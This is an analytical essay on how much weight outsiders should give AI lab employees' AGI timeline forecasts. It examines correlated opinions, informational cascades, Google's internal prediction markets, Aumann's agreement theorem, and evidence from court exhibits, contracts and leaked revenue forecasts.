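Two well-known former OpenAI researchers expressed different views after leaving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay Kannegieter criticised, still forecast AGI by 2027. Ilya Sutskever, who had been a leading advocate of scaling while at OpenAI, said that the age of scaling was over. Both men were seeking money for new ventures that their public views helped to promote.

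Narayanan and colleagues note that insiders had long hinted that outsiders would worry more if they knew what the labs knew. When former insiders went public with safety concerns, they turned out to rely mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. This is some evidence that people can feel better informed than they are, but it concerns the dangers of models before 2025, not current timelines.

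METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to giving outsiders temporary access. METR's sceptical staff moved towards the insiders' view of how fast AI is improving, and selection into Anthropic can't explain that shift. But they did not publish their individual AGI timelines from before and after the visit.

A stronger test would be to recruit economists and superforecasters, record their timelines, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would read METR's full assessment in confidence, and the other would read the public version. If the first group's timelines became much shorter than the second's, the redacted evidence would be a good reason for short timelines. If both groups changed their forecasts by the same amount, it would be hard to argue that outsiders were missing much.

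## How colleagues' opinions come to depend on one another

Suppose a researcher who expects AGI in 2045 joins a lab where her colleagues expect it much earlier. If their confidence changes her mind, a survey will show one more person with short timelines, though she has added no evidence. Selection brings like-minded people into a lab, and working together can then make their opinions even more alike. Agreement among a thousand employees may therefore be no stronger evidence than agreement among a handful.

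### What a thousand opinions are worth

Suppose each employee's forecast of when AGI will arrive is typically wrong by five years. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average of 1,000 forecasts is typically wrong by only about two months. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, averaging removes much less of them. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error and r the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of n forecasts then has a variance of

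σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between employees' forecast errors is 0.3, 1,000 employees count as about 3.3 independent people. Their average forecast is then typically wrong by 2.7 years, compared with two months if their errors were independent.

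| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the errors in colleagues' opinions have a correlation of r, their opinions are equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones, however many people the lab employs. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also calculated how many independent experts a group of dependent ones is equivalent to. Conversation can make the problem worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's predictions became more correlated when they could see one another's, which can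 make the group less accurate.

Nobody has published a measurement of r for lab employees' timelines, so 0.3 is only an illustration. r measures how far employees share errors, which is different from how far they agree. For example, if they all gave the right date, they would agree completely without sharing any errors.

### How a cascade starts

People can ignore good evidence even if everyone reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens when people decide one after another and can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

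In a simple example, researchers decide in turn whether to join a project that is worth joining only if AGI is near. They all start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it is. Each then gets a piece of private evidence that has a 70 percent chance of pointing the right way.

1. The first researcher follows her own evidence.
2. The second can work out the first one's evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
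3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them even if her own evidence points the other way, because their two decisions outweigh it. If they made different choices, she is in the same position as the first researcher and follows her own evidence.
4. Once the third researcher copies the others, her choice reveals nothing about her evidence. The fourth therefore knows no more than she did and copies too, as does everyone after him.

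This is an informational cascade. After two researchers, there is a 59.5 percent chance that a correct cascade has begun, a 19.5 percent chance that a wrong one has, and a 21 percent chance that neither has, in which case the process starts again. Eventually, the group ends up in the correct cascade about 75 percent of the time and the wrong one about 25 percent. A single researcher alone would be right 70 percent of the time, so the other 999 add very little. If 11 of them had each written down their evidence in secret and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92 percent of the time.

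The exact figure depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. If they follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the group is correct about 84 percent of the time.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and all start out thinking A is 51 percent likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine of them then get evidence favouring B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first's, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also picks A. Her choice is sensible, but the third person learns nothing from it, and all 100 end up at A. If she had followed her own evidence, everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee shows that a group can do better if the first few people can't see what the others chose.

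A cascade can form only when people reveal little of what they know, as they do when they make a yes-or-no choice. If the first researcher had stated a probability instead, she would have said 70 or 30 percent. After hearing 70, the second would have said 84 percent if his evidence agreed and 50 percent if it didn't, and the third could have worked out what both had seen. Cascades are therefore more likely when employees see who joins which team, or hear that "AGI is close", than when they compare detailed forecasts.

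### Why the cause of agreement matters

Employees may also agree because they have all seen the same evidence, or because they have something to lose by disagreeing. An outsider should treat these cases differently. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near, then hears 1,000 employees say that it is. The table uses invented numbers.

| Why all 1,000 agree | Evidence behind the agreement | Outsider's new estimate |
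|---|---|---|
| A cascade among people whose evidence is right 70 percent of the time | What the first few people knew | 43 percent |
| They have all seen one experiment that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time | One experiment | 69 percent |
| They would say so whatever they believed | None | 20 percent |

A single employee with 70 percent reliable evidence would have raised her estimate to 37 percent, so the cascade of 1,000 is only slightly stronger evidence. If all 1,000 had seen the same experiment, one honest employee who described it would be as useful as all of them. The others could still help by checking that this employee had understood it.

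Near-unanimous agreement can be a sign that people's opinions are not independent. If 1,000 people each had independent evidence that was right 70 percent of the time, about 300 of them should disagree with the rest. When 91 percent of Anthropic's staff give the same answer about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, either their evidence is very strong or something else, such as who joined the company, has made their answers alike.

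Asking employees for their reasons would help separate the causes. Those in a cascade would mostly cite their colleagues' opinions, while those with shared evidence would describe the same few results. Social pressure should create a gap between what staff say in meetings and what they say in anonymous surveys. It can also make AI look weaker, and may have done so when Anthropic followed up on only the less reassuring answers in its survey of 16 employees.

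The causes also differ in how long the agreement lasts. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when a group punishes dissent, or its members like to conform, agreement gets harder to break the longer it continues. By contrast, a cascade never gets stronger, because everyone after the first few adds no new information. If a lab's staff abruptly changed their minds after a minor disappointment, that would suggest their earlier consensus had been a cascade.

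### What Google's employees bet on

The best evidence of how opinions spread inside a technology company comes from Google. In April 2005, it began letting employees bet on questions about the company, such as how many users Gmail would have by the end of the quarter. They used play money to trade shares that paid out if a particular answer was right, so a share's price was an estimate of that answer's probability. Each quarter, Google converted their play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total.

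Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, matched the trades of 1,463 employees with records of where they sat. An employee trading shares in an outcome was 12 to 20 percent more likely to be a buyer than a seller if a colleague ten feet away already held those shares. The effect faded with distance, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Employees who turned to each other for advice at work also traded alike, but friendship made little difference.

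Sitting together seems to have caused much of the similarity between neighbours' trades. Cowgill and colleagues tested whether like-minded people had instead chosen to sit together, using the office moves that Google's American staff made about every 90 days. An employee's trades resembled those of current neighbours and of people who had sat nearby three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of people who would become neighbours three months later.

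Google's employees also shared an optimistic bias, overpricing outcomes that were good for the company by about 10 percentage points on average. The bias was larger after Google's share price rose, and newly hired staff were especially likely to bet on good news. The bias appeared only in questions about things that employees largely controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time. This is a concern for timelines because employees who predict when their lab will automate its own research are partly predicting when their own project will finish.

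Even so, the markets were fairly accurate. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared markets at three companies with experts' forecasts. At Ford, employees' bets on weekly sales had a mean squared error about a quarter lower than the company's official forecasts, though a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz built forecasts from the ranges that product managers had picked for each question, which were meant to be equally likely. The market's error was 27 percent lower than that of these forecasts, but the managers may not have put much effort into choosing the ranges.

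When Google employees bet on company projects, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades. They were more optimistic than other traders, and their inside knowledge earned them no extra profit. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money, and their trades helped correct prices. By analogy, an experienced engineer on another team may judge a lab's most ambitious project better than the people building it.

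Google's bets were mostly on matters outside the traders' main jobs, so chance conversations between neighbours may have affected them more than they would affect AI researchers' views about AI. But Dan Schwarz, who built a second internal market at Google in 2020, reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that he again found optimism and similarity between neighbours, though he gives no figures.

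### Gossip, job moves and closed projects

No frontier lab has published a similar record of its employees' opinions. Schwarz reports that Anthropic had started an internal prediction market by the summer of 2024. Its trades could show how closely colleagues' forecasts move together. Until a lab releases such data, outsiders have to rely on interviews, news reports and second-hand accounts.

Those accounts suggest that opinions can easily spread between companies. Buck says he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another, and that some labs are good at tracking rumours about their rivals. People also take their beliefs with them when they change jobs. Amodei and Kaplan brought their experience with scaling laws from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the two companies' early confidence in scaling came partly from the same people.

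This matters when an outsider counts a second lab's opinion as confirmation of the first's. Suppose two large labs are the same size, and the errors in any two employees' opinions have a correlation of 0.3 if they work at the same lab and 0.1 if they work at different labs. The employees of both labs together then count as about five independent people, and those of one lab count as about 3.3. If gossip and job moves raise the correlation between the labs to 0.3 as well, the second lab's opinion adds almost no information.

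Secrecy within a company can keep opinions independent. If two teams that could not see each other's work reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two people at neighbouring desks. But secrecy also stops people from combining what they know. While working at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, Schwarz tried to pool engineers' forecasts of which projects would make the cars safer. One executive said this would help divisions share their safety measurements, then added that his own division was trying to restrict that information.

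A closed project can also create the conditions for a cascade. Colleagues outside it may notice that respected researchers have asked to join, or that the project has received more computing power, but, as in the 1992 model, they can't see the evidence behind these decisions.

Information can also fail to reach the people who most need it. Schwarz recalls that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT surprised Google's management much more than its language-model researchers. Google's internal market had begun a forecasting contest on language models six months earlier, but the questions were mostly about Google's own products and models, while executives needed forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI.

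### When feedback breaks a cascade

Lab employees do argue with one another. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their companies should release or even train more powerful models. The researchers quoted in METR's assessment of Anthropic disagreed about why progress had sped up. The chief scientists of the two companies have also publicly disagreed about how informative pretraining loss is.

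Arguments help because people have to give their reasons. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a wrong cascade can last forever if people see only each other's choices, but if they can see each other's evidence, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's behaviour. However, an argument about one question doesn't necessarily test the answer to another. Two employees who disagree about whether a model is safe to release may both assume that AGI is three years away and never have to defend that estimate.

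Labs also get frequent feedback, such as benchmark scores and failed training runs, that gives everyone new evidence at the same time. A little of this evidence can break a cascade. In the example with 70 percent reliable evidence, the odds that a cascade is correct are only about three to one, however many people have joined it. One contrary public result, as reliable as a single person's evidence, reduces the odds to about 1.3 to one. The next person whose own evidence also disagrees with the crowd should then follow that evidence. A cascade about what a lab's models can do is therefore unlikely to last long if the lab tests them every week.

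Feedback on timelines comes much more slowly. Google's staff learned the answers to their questions every quarter, and their optimism had largely disappeared after ten quarters. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the markets' improvement to traders learning from experience and less skilled traders dropping out. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2036 has to wait a decade for a single answer, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. The answer to a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will come much sooner, but still too late for anyone who has to plan now.

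Until a lab reaches AGI, results from new models can correct its staff's shared mistakes about how fast AI is improving, but they do much less to correct shared mistakes about how far away AGI is. The staff could correctly predict every new model's scores and still share a mistaken belief about how many more models it will take to reach AGI.

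## What disagreement among insiders shows

Agreement inside a lab can be weak evidence because colleagues influence one another, but disagreement can be informative. If a lab's private records pointed clearly to a date for AGI, employees who had read them would give roughly that date. If those employees differ by ten years or more, the records probably don't settle the question, and an outsider who read them would still face much the same argument.

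### When two honest people should agree

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that sets a standard for how much disagreement to expect. If two people have the same prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal (Aumann 1976, *Agreeing to Disagree*). A prior is the probability a person gives before seeing the evidence. An estimate is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

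The theorem doesn't require the two people, say Ann and Ben, to have seen the same evidence. If Ann's estimate of 80 percent is common knowledge, her evidence must lead her to 80 percent in every situation that their common knowledge doesn't rule out. Her average estimate over all these situations is therefore also 80 percent. Ben's estimate likewise equals his average over the same situations. Both averages are for the same event and use the same prior, so they can't differ.

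Suppose Ann and Ben work at different labs, and both start with a 50 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028. Ann's experimental results are four times as likely if this happens as if it doesn't, so she raises her estimate to 80 percent. Ben's are half as likely if it happens as if it doesn't, so he lowers his to 33 percent. If their evidence is independent, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is from the other's estimate. The combined odds are two to one, so both move to 67 percent without revealing their experiments. Secrecy between labs therefore doesn't fully justify disagreement between insiders.

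But if Ben had started at 10 percent, the same combined evidence would leave him at 18 percent and Ann at 67. Nobody has a proven way to choose a prior for something that has never happened, so researchers can easily start this far apart.

People with the same prior can also fail to agree. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but his theorem doesn't state, and showed that relaxing any one of them can allow disagreement. For example, it must be common knowledge that both people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and that they learn only true things. A DeepMind researcher who suspects Anthropic's staff of wishful thinking, or of trusting a faulty benchmark, has a reason to discount their estimates.

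Forecasters are often discussing different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the arrival of a particular ability, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

### Evidence and interpretation

The law of total variance divides the spread in a group's forecasts into two parts. If T is the year a person forecasts and D is the data that person has seen, then

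Var(T) = Var(E[T | D]) + E[Var(T | D)]

E[T | D] is the average forecast of people who have seen the same data. The first term therefore measures how much forecasts differ because people have seen different data. The second term is the average variance among people who have seen the same data, which comes from differences in how they interpret it.

In an invented example, half of a group are insiders with equal access to private data and half are outsiders. The insiders' average forecast is 2035 and the outsiders' is 2045, with a standard deviation of eight years in each half. Each average is five years from the overall average of 2040, so the variance between the halves is 5², or 25. The variance within each half is 8², or 64. Access therefore accounts for 25/89, or 28 percent, of the total variance. If the outsiders read the private data and all moved their forecasts ten years earlier,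 the standard deviation of the whole group would fall only from 9.4 years to 8.

Even the 28 percent is probably too high, because selection into the labs could produce some of the gap between the averages. Despite the small share, the data would matter a great deal to an outsider if they moved her forecast by ten years. The wide spread among insiders means only that the data don't lead everyone who sees them to the same date.

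A narrow spread is harder to interpret. If the insiders' standard deviation were two years, their data might have settled the question, but they might also have copied one another or joined with the same beliefs. Knowing which questions they agree on would help. Test results should lead employees to agree on what next year's models can do, but much less on when AGI will arrive. Pressure to conform could lead them to agree on both. If a lab's staff agreed as closely about AI in 2040 as about the next model's scores, outsiders should suspect that something other than data was the reason.

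### Forecasts from people with lab access

No public survey measures how much timelines vary among employees with equal access to private information, so outsiders must rely on individual statements. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports a remark by Demis Hassabis that dates AGI only loosely, because it is about what AGI will make possible.

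The later forecasts come from two podcast interviews. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined its board, gave his own view, not the company's, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Person | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
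|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | June 2025 | AGI lets people start to colonise the galaxy | From 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
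| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly at OpenAI | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Hassabis and Erdil work at the same company, yet their dates are about ten years apart. Some of that gap comes from their using different milestones, and Hassabis probably sees more of DeepMind's plans than Erdil does. But access can't explain why Kokotajlo, who no longer has inside access, expects superhuman AI sooner than Erdil. Outsiders don't always give later dates either. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

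These are too few people to estimate how much insiders' views vary, and anyone invited to discuss timelines on a podcast is likely to have unusual views. Less prominent staff seem to disagree too. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that some company researchers it respected were saying, in private as well as in public, that they expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. It gave their claims limited weight because many other researchers had longer timelines.

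Erdil's forecast has changed only modestly since he was an outsider. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, before he joined DeepMind, he expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does in around 2045. His median for full automation is now 2040. Public progress in AI over that time was large enough to explain a five-year shift without any private data.

### One crux behind a gap of many years

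Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to whether there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI research becomes self-sustaining on a fixed stock of chips and a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence about a year after such a singularity begins (Lifland and colleagues describe the model in their November update). Erdil could accept that prediction and still doubt that the singularity will begin.

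Disagreement about this one probability can move a forecaster's median arrival date by more than a decade. Suppose superhuman AI arrives before 2030 if the loop takes hold, and is otherwise equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2060. Someone who gives the loop a 55 percent chance then has a median before 2030, while someone who gives it 15 percent has a median of about 2042.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of one to four, and a 50 percent chance is even odds. Erdil would move from 20 percent to 50 if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if superhuman AI is coming before 2029 as if it isn't. A lab could conceivably find evidence that strong, but Erdil says the evidence so far isn't enough for high confidence in the loop. He and Kokotajlo discussed their reasons for well over an hour and agreed on more than Patel had expected,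 but they still disagreed on this.

### Different readings of the same records

A lab's staff can differ even in their estimates of how much AI helps them now. In a LessWrong post, wunan quotes a thread about Anthropic's survey of people who used one of its models heavily. Their median estimate of their own uplift was 2, but the mean was over 3. At least half of them answered 2 or less, so the upper half must have averaged more than 4. AI may have helped some of them much more than others, but they may also have judged similar uplift differently.

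METR's assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case because it removed several of the usual reasons for disagreement. Researchers from METR and Anthropic could examine the same records, had weeks to talk, and were asking how fast one company was improving its models. Yet METR reports that researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, "most" of the METR staff on the project judged that progress had about doubled, which suggests that the team was not unanimous.

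METR's central estimate and Anthropic's private one were both close to two, so the two groups could be unsure of the answer without disagreeing much about it. But if the same records can leave experts this unsure about a company's current speed, those records are unlikely to be enough to determine when AGI will arrive.

### Agreement after new evidence

Private data can also reduce disagreement, as it did when METR's sceptical staff moved towards Anthropic's view. The AI Futures Project's forecasters then moved closer to one another. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, but by November both thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

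The group still disagreed about whether AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Estimates ranged from 35 to 65 percent, about a 3.4-fold difference in odds. The forecasters agreed more closely about the nearer milestone than about this later one, as we would expect if they had useful data, but they work together and may have influenced one another.

Cotra called the public assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. After reading it, Mowshowitz still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Some of the convergence may have come from greater trust in the labs, because METR had checked a claim that outsiders had heard but not believed.

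### One-year and ten-year questions

The longer the forecast, the more its date depends on assumptions that current data can't test. For example, Lifland and colleagues say people disagree strongly about how far the trend in METR's time horizon will curve upwards, which can produce "vastly different predictions".

Suppose the horizon is eight hours today and the next doubling takes four months. One forecaster expects every later doubling to take four months too, while another expects each to take 15 percent less time than the one before.

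| Time from now | Horizon if doublings stay at four months | Horizon if each doubling is 15 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64 hours | About 100 hours |
| 2 years | 512 hours | More than 50 working years |
| 27 months | About 860 hours | No finite limit |

After a year, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.6, which measurement error could easily hide. An insider who sees results three months early can't yet tell which forecast is right. But one forecaster expects AI to handle tasks of any length within 27 months, while the other expects it to handle tasks that take a person about five months by then.

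Forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon each milestone requires. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The model was public, and he had no measurement showing that one year was the right threshold.

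Private data is therefore most useful for one-year questions about what labs already measure, such as how capable the next models will be. It is less useful for predicting whether a sudden break from the trend will happen within a year. Christiano gives about a 33 percent chance of superintelligence within a year. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent over three years, divided evenly, gives about 3 to 7 percent for the first year, even though his milestone is probably easier to reach.

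Forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Lab staff may see which forecast is closer a few months before the public does. Ten-year forecasts can't be checked so soon, and insiders already disagree about them by a decade or more. So an insider's date for AGI in the 2030s or 2040s probably depends more on her assumptions about feedback loops and thresholds than on her lab's records.

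## What court exhibits, leaks and filings reveal about private expectations

Insiders may not believe the dates they give in public, because predicting that AGI is near helps a lab raise money and hire staff, and predicting that it is far off can calm regulators. Documents written for other readers, such as internal budgets and sworn testimony, can help check those public dates. An executive who privately expected AGI in 2045 could tell a journalist 2028 with little risk, but building his company's budget around 2028 would waste money, and swearing to that date in court could be perjury.

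Some kinds of document are harder to fake than others. The table puts the hardest first.

| Document | Intended readers | What a lie could cost | Main weakness as evidence about timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Judge and jury | Prosecution for perjury | Witnesses have a stake in the case and may be recalling beliefs from years ago |
| Securities filings | Regulators and investors | Lawsuits and fines | Lawyers avoid dates and list every danger |
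| Internal plans | Managers and staff | Money spent on the wrong things | A plan may be a cautious budget or an ambitious target, not a best guess |
| Private emails | Colleagues and partners | Their trust | The writer may be trying to persuade |
| Investor pitches | Possible investors | Fraud claims over false facts, but rarely over failed forecasts | The writer gains by exaggerating |

This ranking is about deliberate lies. An old email can still be a better guide to what someone expected at the time than testimony is, because the email's writer didn't yet know what would happen.

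### Emails and testimony from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, first sued the company in February 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. The earliest trial exhibit that The Verge (2026) marks as important is an email exchange from June 2015, in which Sam Altman set out a five-part plan for an AI lab. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI, but Altman gave no date. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so he had no private results to base one on.

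A July 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, to Musk and another founder, Greg Brockman, is more useful for forecasting. It became public in November 2024. Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming contests, and chatbots would be convincing. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use enough compute to produce AGI if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years, which put AGI as early as 2023 to 2025.

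Sutskever was much better at predicting what AI would learn to do than when or how. ChatGPT appeared about two years after his deadline for convincing chatbots. AI reached the top level in programming contests about five years late and proved famous theorems about six years late. Robotics is still unsolved. He also expected AGI to come from agents competing in simulations, not from language models.

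He may have been making a case for more chips, since Musk was a major funder. His reasons were mostly public. He cited recent work by Google and Facebook on training with far more computing power, and expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He also gave estimates of how many chips rival labs had, which few outsiders would have known, but he mentioned no secret OpenAI result that pointed to AGI.

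OpenAI had been vaguer in public. At its launch in December 2015, it said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. But by November 2018, Sutskever was telling a conference that near-term AGI was a serious possibility, though his private forecast was more precise.

The sworn evidence is less informative about timing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk testified in April 2026 that any for-profit arm was supposed to close once AGI was "figured out". According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's AGI plan. The founders evidently took AGI seriously as a goal, but neither account gives a date for reaching it.

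The newsletter Sources reports that the court also unsealed parts of 2025 depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Their views in 2025 would be far more relevant than emails from 2017. But the case was about OpenAI's mission and Altman's conduct, so the lawyers had little reason to ask when anyone expected AGI. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. The verdict doesn't settle whose account of the early plans was right.

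Brockman's journals show that private writing can differ from public statements. According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, Brockman wrote about wanting $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie". OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journals selectively. No entry seems to have emerged in which Brockman doubted that AGI was coming, but Musk's lawyers weren't looking for one.

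### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The trial made their 36-page contract public, and Lopatto and Field (2026) quote its definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had published nearly the same definition in its charter the year before, so its private and public positions matched on this point.

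The definition of AGI mattered because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft did not cover it, so Microsoft would lose access to new technology just as it became most valuable. If Microsoft had expected AGI within five years, it would have demanded a lot in return for accepting this, but if it thought AGI was 50 years away, it was giving up very little. The two companies could therefore have signed the same contract while holding very different timelines. Such a clause is easiest to agree on when the side giving up the rights thinks AGI is remote.

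In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. This test has little to do with the milestones in most timelines, because a lab could build a superhuman AI researcher while still losing money, or earn $100 billion from chatbots that could not replace scientists.

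OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 to require that an independent panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The inclusion of that last condition suggests that at least one of the companies thought AGI was possible before 2030. But a company will pay lawyers to prepare for an event that it considers only 5 percent likely, so the condition doesn't show that either company thought AGI was likely by then.

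### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic pitch deck for investors. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, trained with about 10^25 operations. It predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also believed that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

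The last prediction gave investors a strong reason to invest immediately, so Anthropic might have included it whether or not its founders believed it. But Dario Amodei made a similar forecast publicly in August 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. Both forecasts concerned 2025 or 2026.

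Amodei's prediction about conversation came true roughly on time, and AI has begun to automate programming. The prediction about an unbeatable lead has not come true so far, since even open-weight models were only about three months behind in December 2026.

Anthropic's private plan for its next model would have helped outsiders predict how much compute it would use. But the forecasts of automation and market dominance depended on how useful the extra compute would be. Outside researchers could try to estimate this from published scaling laws, and Anthropic could not test in advance whether rivals would catch up.

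### Revenue forecasts and the pace of AI

Companies also forecast revenue internally, and these forecasts leak more often than forecasts of AGI. In April 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected revenue of about $174 billion in 2030. Altman had written three months earlier that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The revenue forecast is only about 1 percent of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers pay their staff each year, which looks low for a company that expects to automate most work.

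The two statements can still be consistent. Suppose AI took over a tenth of that paid work, worth $1.5 trillion, but competition between labs cut the price to a tenth of what people had charged. The labs together would then earn $150 billion. OpenAI may also have given investors a cautious figure it was confident of beating. The forecast is therefore evidence against a belief that AGI would quickly make OpenAI enormously rich, but only weak evidence against a belief in AGI by 2030.

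Anthropic's forecasts were too low. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the company was aiming for an annual revenue rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its best case. Anthropic's investor page lists revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is an annual rate of $68 billion, more than twice its internal best case.

A forecast for the next few months was much more accurate. Augment Pulse lists leaked figures showing revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a forecast of $10.9 billion for the second. The share filing later gave a half-year total of $16.3 billion, according to The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.5 billion, roughly 6 percent above the forecast.

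The leaked forecast of a $559 million operating profit for the second quarter is harder to check. For the half-year, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules but a profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure, so a leaked profit figure is hard to interpret unless the leak specifies the measure. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, had already complained in September that stories about Anthropic's profits relied on undefined accounting.

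These forecasts are evidence that insiders' claims about growth are not all hype, because staff who mainly wanted to impress investors would not have underestimated revenue so badly. But they also suggest that insiders' foresight is limited, since Anthropic's managers knew their product, customers and plans and still failed to predict the following year's revenue. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI progress. Its quarterly growth fell from about 140 percent in the second quarter to about 48 percent in the third, although METR found no slowdown in Anthropic's research.

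### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic (2026) sent US regulators a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June. Three days later, it published its claim that AI was beginning to build itself. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The claim could help sell shares, so the legally binding documents that followed are a useful comparison.

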